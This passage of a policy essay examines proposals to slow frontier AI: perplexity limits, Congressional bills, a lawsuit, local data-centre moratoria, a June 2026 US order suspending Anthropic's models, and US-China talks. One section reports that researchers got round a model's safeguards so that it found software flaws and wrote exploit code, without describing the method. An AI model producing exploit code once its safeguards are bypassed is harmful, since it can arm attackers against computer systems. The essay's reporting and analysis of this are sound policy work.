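A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit would therefore be a perplexity that no company could go below without permission. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it reflects general ability, so nobody would have to list every dangerous skill in advance.

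Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

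This last objection is serious. A cap on compute is similarly weakened when developers find methods that need less of it. Companies that agree to restrict what they make may also violate American antitrust law, so they would probably want the government's approval. Still, two rivals were at least discussing how to measure a limit on both of them, which the 2023 letter had failed to bring about.

### Congress and the courts

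Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, 2026) argued that the bill would apply to systems already in use. A ban on something nobody has built needs to cover the steps towards it, as the biologists debating mirror bacteria found, and every step it covers creates more opponents. In November Casar made a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

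The SAFE AI Act is less sweeping and has one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials block dangerous models. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow, so the bill is the closest thing in Congress to a pacing rule. But it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). At its recent pace, AI could advance a lot in that time. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

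On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers.

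Using those warnings as evidence is clever, but the plaintiffs' case is hard to win. A private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must normally have lost money or property, and most of the danger lies in the future. A judge would also have to decide which models are too advanced, which Congress has not settled. If the nonprofits won, the order would bind only the companies they sued, but it would still matter a great deal because those companies include most of the leading American developers.

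### Data centres

Town councils have more direct power over AI than Congress has so far used, because data centres need land, water and planning permits. In August 2025, after residents objected to a secretive project near the city's wells, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year. Dozens of American towns and counties have adopted their own moratoria, including at least ten in Georgia by early 2026.

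Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, they blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects. But most of the projects were only delayed, and the biggest technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 alone.

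A company that loses one site can usually build at another. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much electricity, and many developers went to Johor, Malaysia. Local moratoria have stopped particular buildings and raised costs, but they could slow AI as a whole only if so many places adopted them that companies ran short of sites with enough power. Most residents who support moratoria worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and a developer who addresses those complaints may win them over.

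### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

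The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and provides it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the method could produce a working cyber weapon, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit.

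The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence from that moment, with no public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In July, the head of the bureau responsible told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

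The order's legality is doubtful. People who use Fable over the internet receive answers to their questions, but never the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export is a considerable stretch, since the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Officials could respond that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a copy. But the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

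The government lifted the controls a week later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos came back only for American organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

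The episode shows that a government can stop the deployment of a leading AI model in an evening, without a vote or a court order. The halt was quick partly because both models ran on computers the company controlled and the company obeyed. The government could not have recalled a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded. Italy had done something similar on a smaller scale in March 2023, when its data protection authority got OpenAI to block ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later with new privacy measures.

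The June order, as Anthropic described it, did not require the company to delete the models or stop training new ones. Rozenshtein observes that controls on a model's weights would mainly affect foreign researchers at AI companies and, over time, make them very hard to recruit. That would slow development indirectly, but it would also drive expertise abroad.

A direct prohibition would probably need a new law. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which officials can examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not have required permits without authority from Congress. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter to Anthropic amounted to the compulsory approval system that the order had ruled out ten days earlier.

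The government also had little wish to stop development. It was worried about hackers and foreign access, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic said it had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people, so many users could complain. Users would lose nothing at first under a ban on training, but investors would notice it immediately.

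There is also reason to doubt that officials were applying a general rule. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models from other companies. But it did ask OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to customers it had vetted, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

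By August officials had finished the voluntary framework but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. A company can hardly comply with a secret standard, and the public can't tell whether officials are enforcing it fairly.

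### Benefits, China and power

OpenAI complained that the June restrictions kept "the best tools" from the people who needed them, including defenders of computer networks, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Other opponents of a halt expect far larger losses. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that allowing those deaths was a form of murder.

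Supporters of a halt often agree about the benefits. Russell, who signed both letters, told the Senate in 2023 that AI able to match humans generally could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, postponing that for one year would cost about $670 trillion. But a catastrophe would destroy the whole value. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the delay and *r* is the chance after it, waiting a year is the better choice on money alone when

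(1 − *r*)/1.05 > 1 − *p*

If *p* is 10 percent, the year of delay has to bring the risk below 5.5 percent. That is a lot to expect from one year of safety research, but the calculation leaves out deaths, both from a catastrophe and from the delay. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be far worse than getting new medicines a year late. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the danger is and whether researchers would use the time well, and much less about whether AI is valuable.

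RANE, a risk consultancy, raised the geopolitical objection that limits on American models threatened to slow innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory, both in developing competing models and in selling them abroad. This is a strong argument against the United States halting alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that includes China, the kind MIRI proposes.

Others fear that a halt would concentrate power. Fisher and Severini recount that Andreessen has accused some company heads of promoting fears about AI to get regulations that would protect a cartel of approved suppliers. The June episode gives this worry some support, since officials decided which organisations could use the most capable model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that month for the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Campaigners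 for a halt answer that superintelligence would give its owners far more power than any licensing office has. Both sides could be right, in which case it matters a great deal who would run the halt and who could overrule them.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began discussing AI more seriously in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios.

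Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

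In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had gone slightly further on one narrow point. They agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. None of the commitments reported in 2026 would limit what a company in either country may train. An incident channel could still be useful, because governments that learn to share information about accidents may later find it easier to accept inspections. But such a channel falls far short of a treaty that lets each side examine the other's data centres.

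### Belief in inevitability

Some scholars think politicians have done so little to restrain AI partly because they believe nobody can. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed the themes in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses repeatedly expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead in it to protect American values.

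William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush. Leach notices a contradiction in the industry's position, since its witnesses described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that heavy regulation would ruin it.

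The hearings record what people said, but they don't show that the belief caused the inaction. Blumenthal may simply have made an accurate forecast, and the competition he called a gold rush is a real obstacle. Leach also goes too far in suggesting that Blumenthal would not consider limiting the companies. Despite his doubts about a pause, Blumenthal joined the Republican senator Josh Hawley in September 2023 in proposing that developers of advanced models should need a licence.

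Fisher and Severini argue that confident forecasts of human-level AI depend on assumptions about history that nobody can prove, such as that technology will keep improving exponentially. In their account, if enough powerful competitors accept these forecasts, each will do everything it can to build it first, and human-level AI could become inevitable largely because they believed it was.

Some of the doubts about AI that they reported in January 2025 now look dated. For instance, they cited economists who found that research was becoming less productive, but AI has since taken over a growing share of research at the leading companies. But their argument about competition doesn't depend on those doubts, as the earlier model of two rivals illustrates. With the larger harm in that model, a government that sees a 20 percent chance that its rival is secretly continuing gets −2 on average by halting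 and −2.8 by continuing. If it comes to believe the chance is 50 percent, it gets −5 by halting and −4 by continuing. Continuing becomes the better choice because the government's opinion of its rival has changed, even though the technology and the danger are the same.

The belief matters only in an assurance game, where both sides would prefer a joint halt. Opinions can also change. In 2021 Altman called the coming technological future "unstoppable", but five years later he proposed points at which companies should stop until they could show that continuing was safe.

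### What the public wants

Polls give politicians less reason for fatalism than the hearings do. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

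The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but its survey didn't show that. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported the present unregulated development. That 95 percent includes people who want ordinary regulation and people with no opinion. The institute was also campaigning for the policy it asked about, so the Gallup result is better evidence, although it concerns safety rules and not a prohibition.

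Neither survey shows how much people would give up for a slower pace, or whether the issue would affect their vote. Someone can want superintelligence to wait and still care more about prices or health care. Residents have filled council meetings to oppose data centres that might raise their electricity bills, which suggests that people act more readily when the effects are local.
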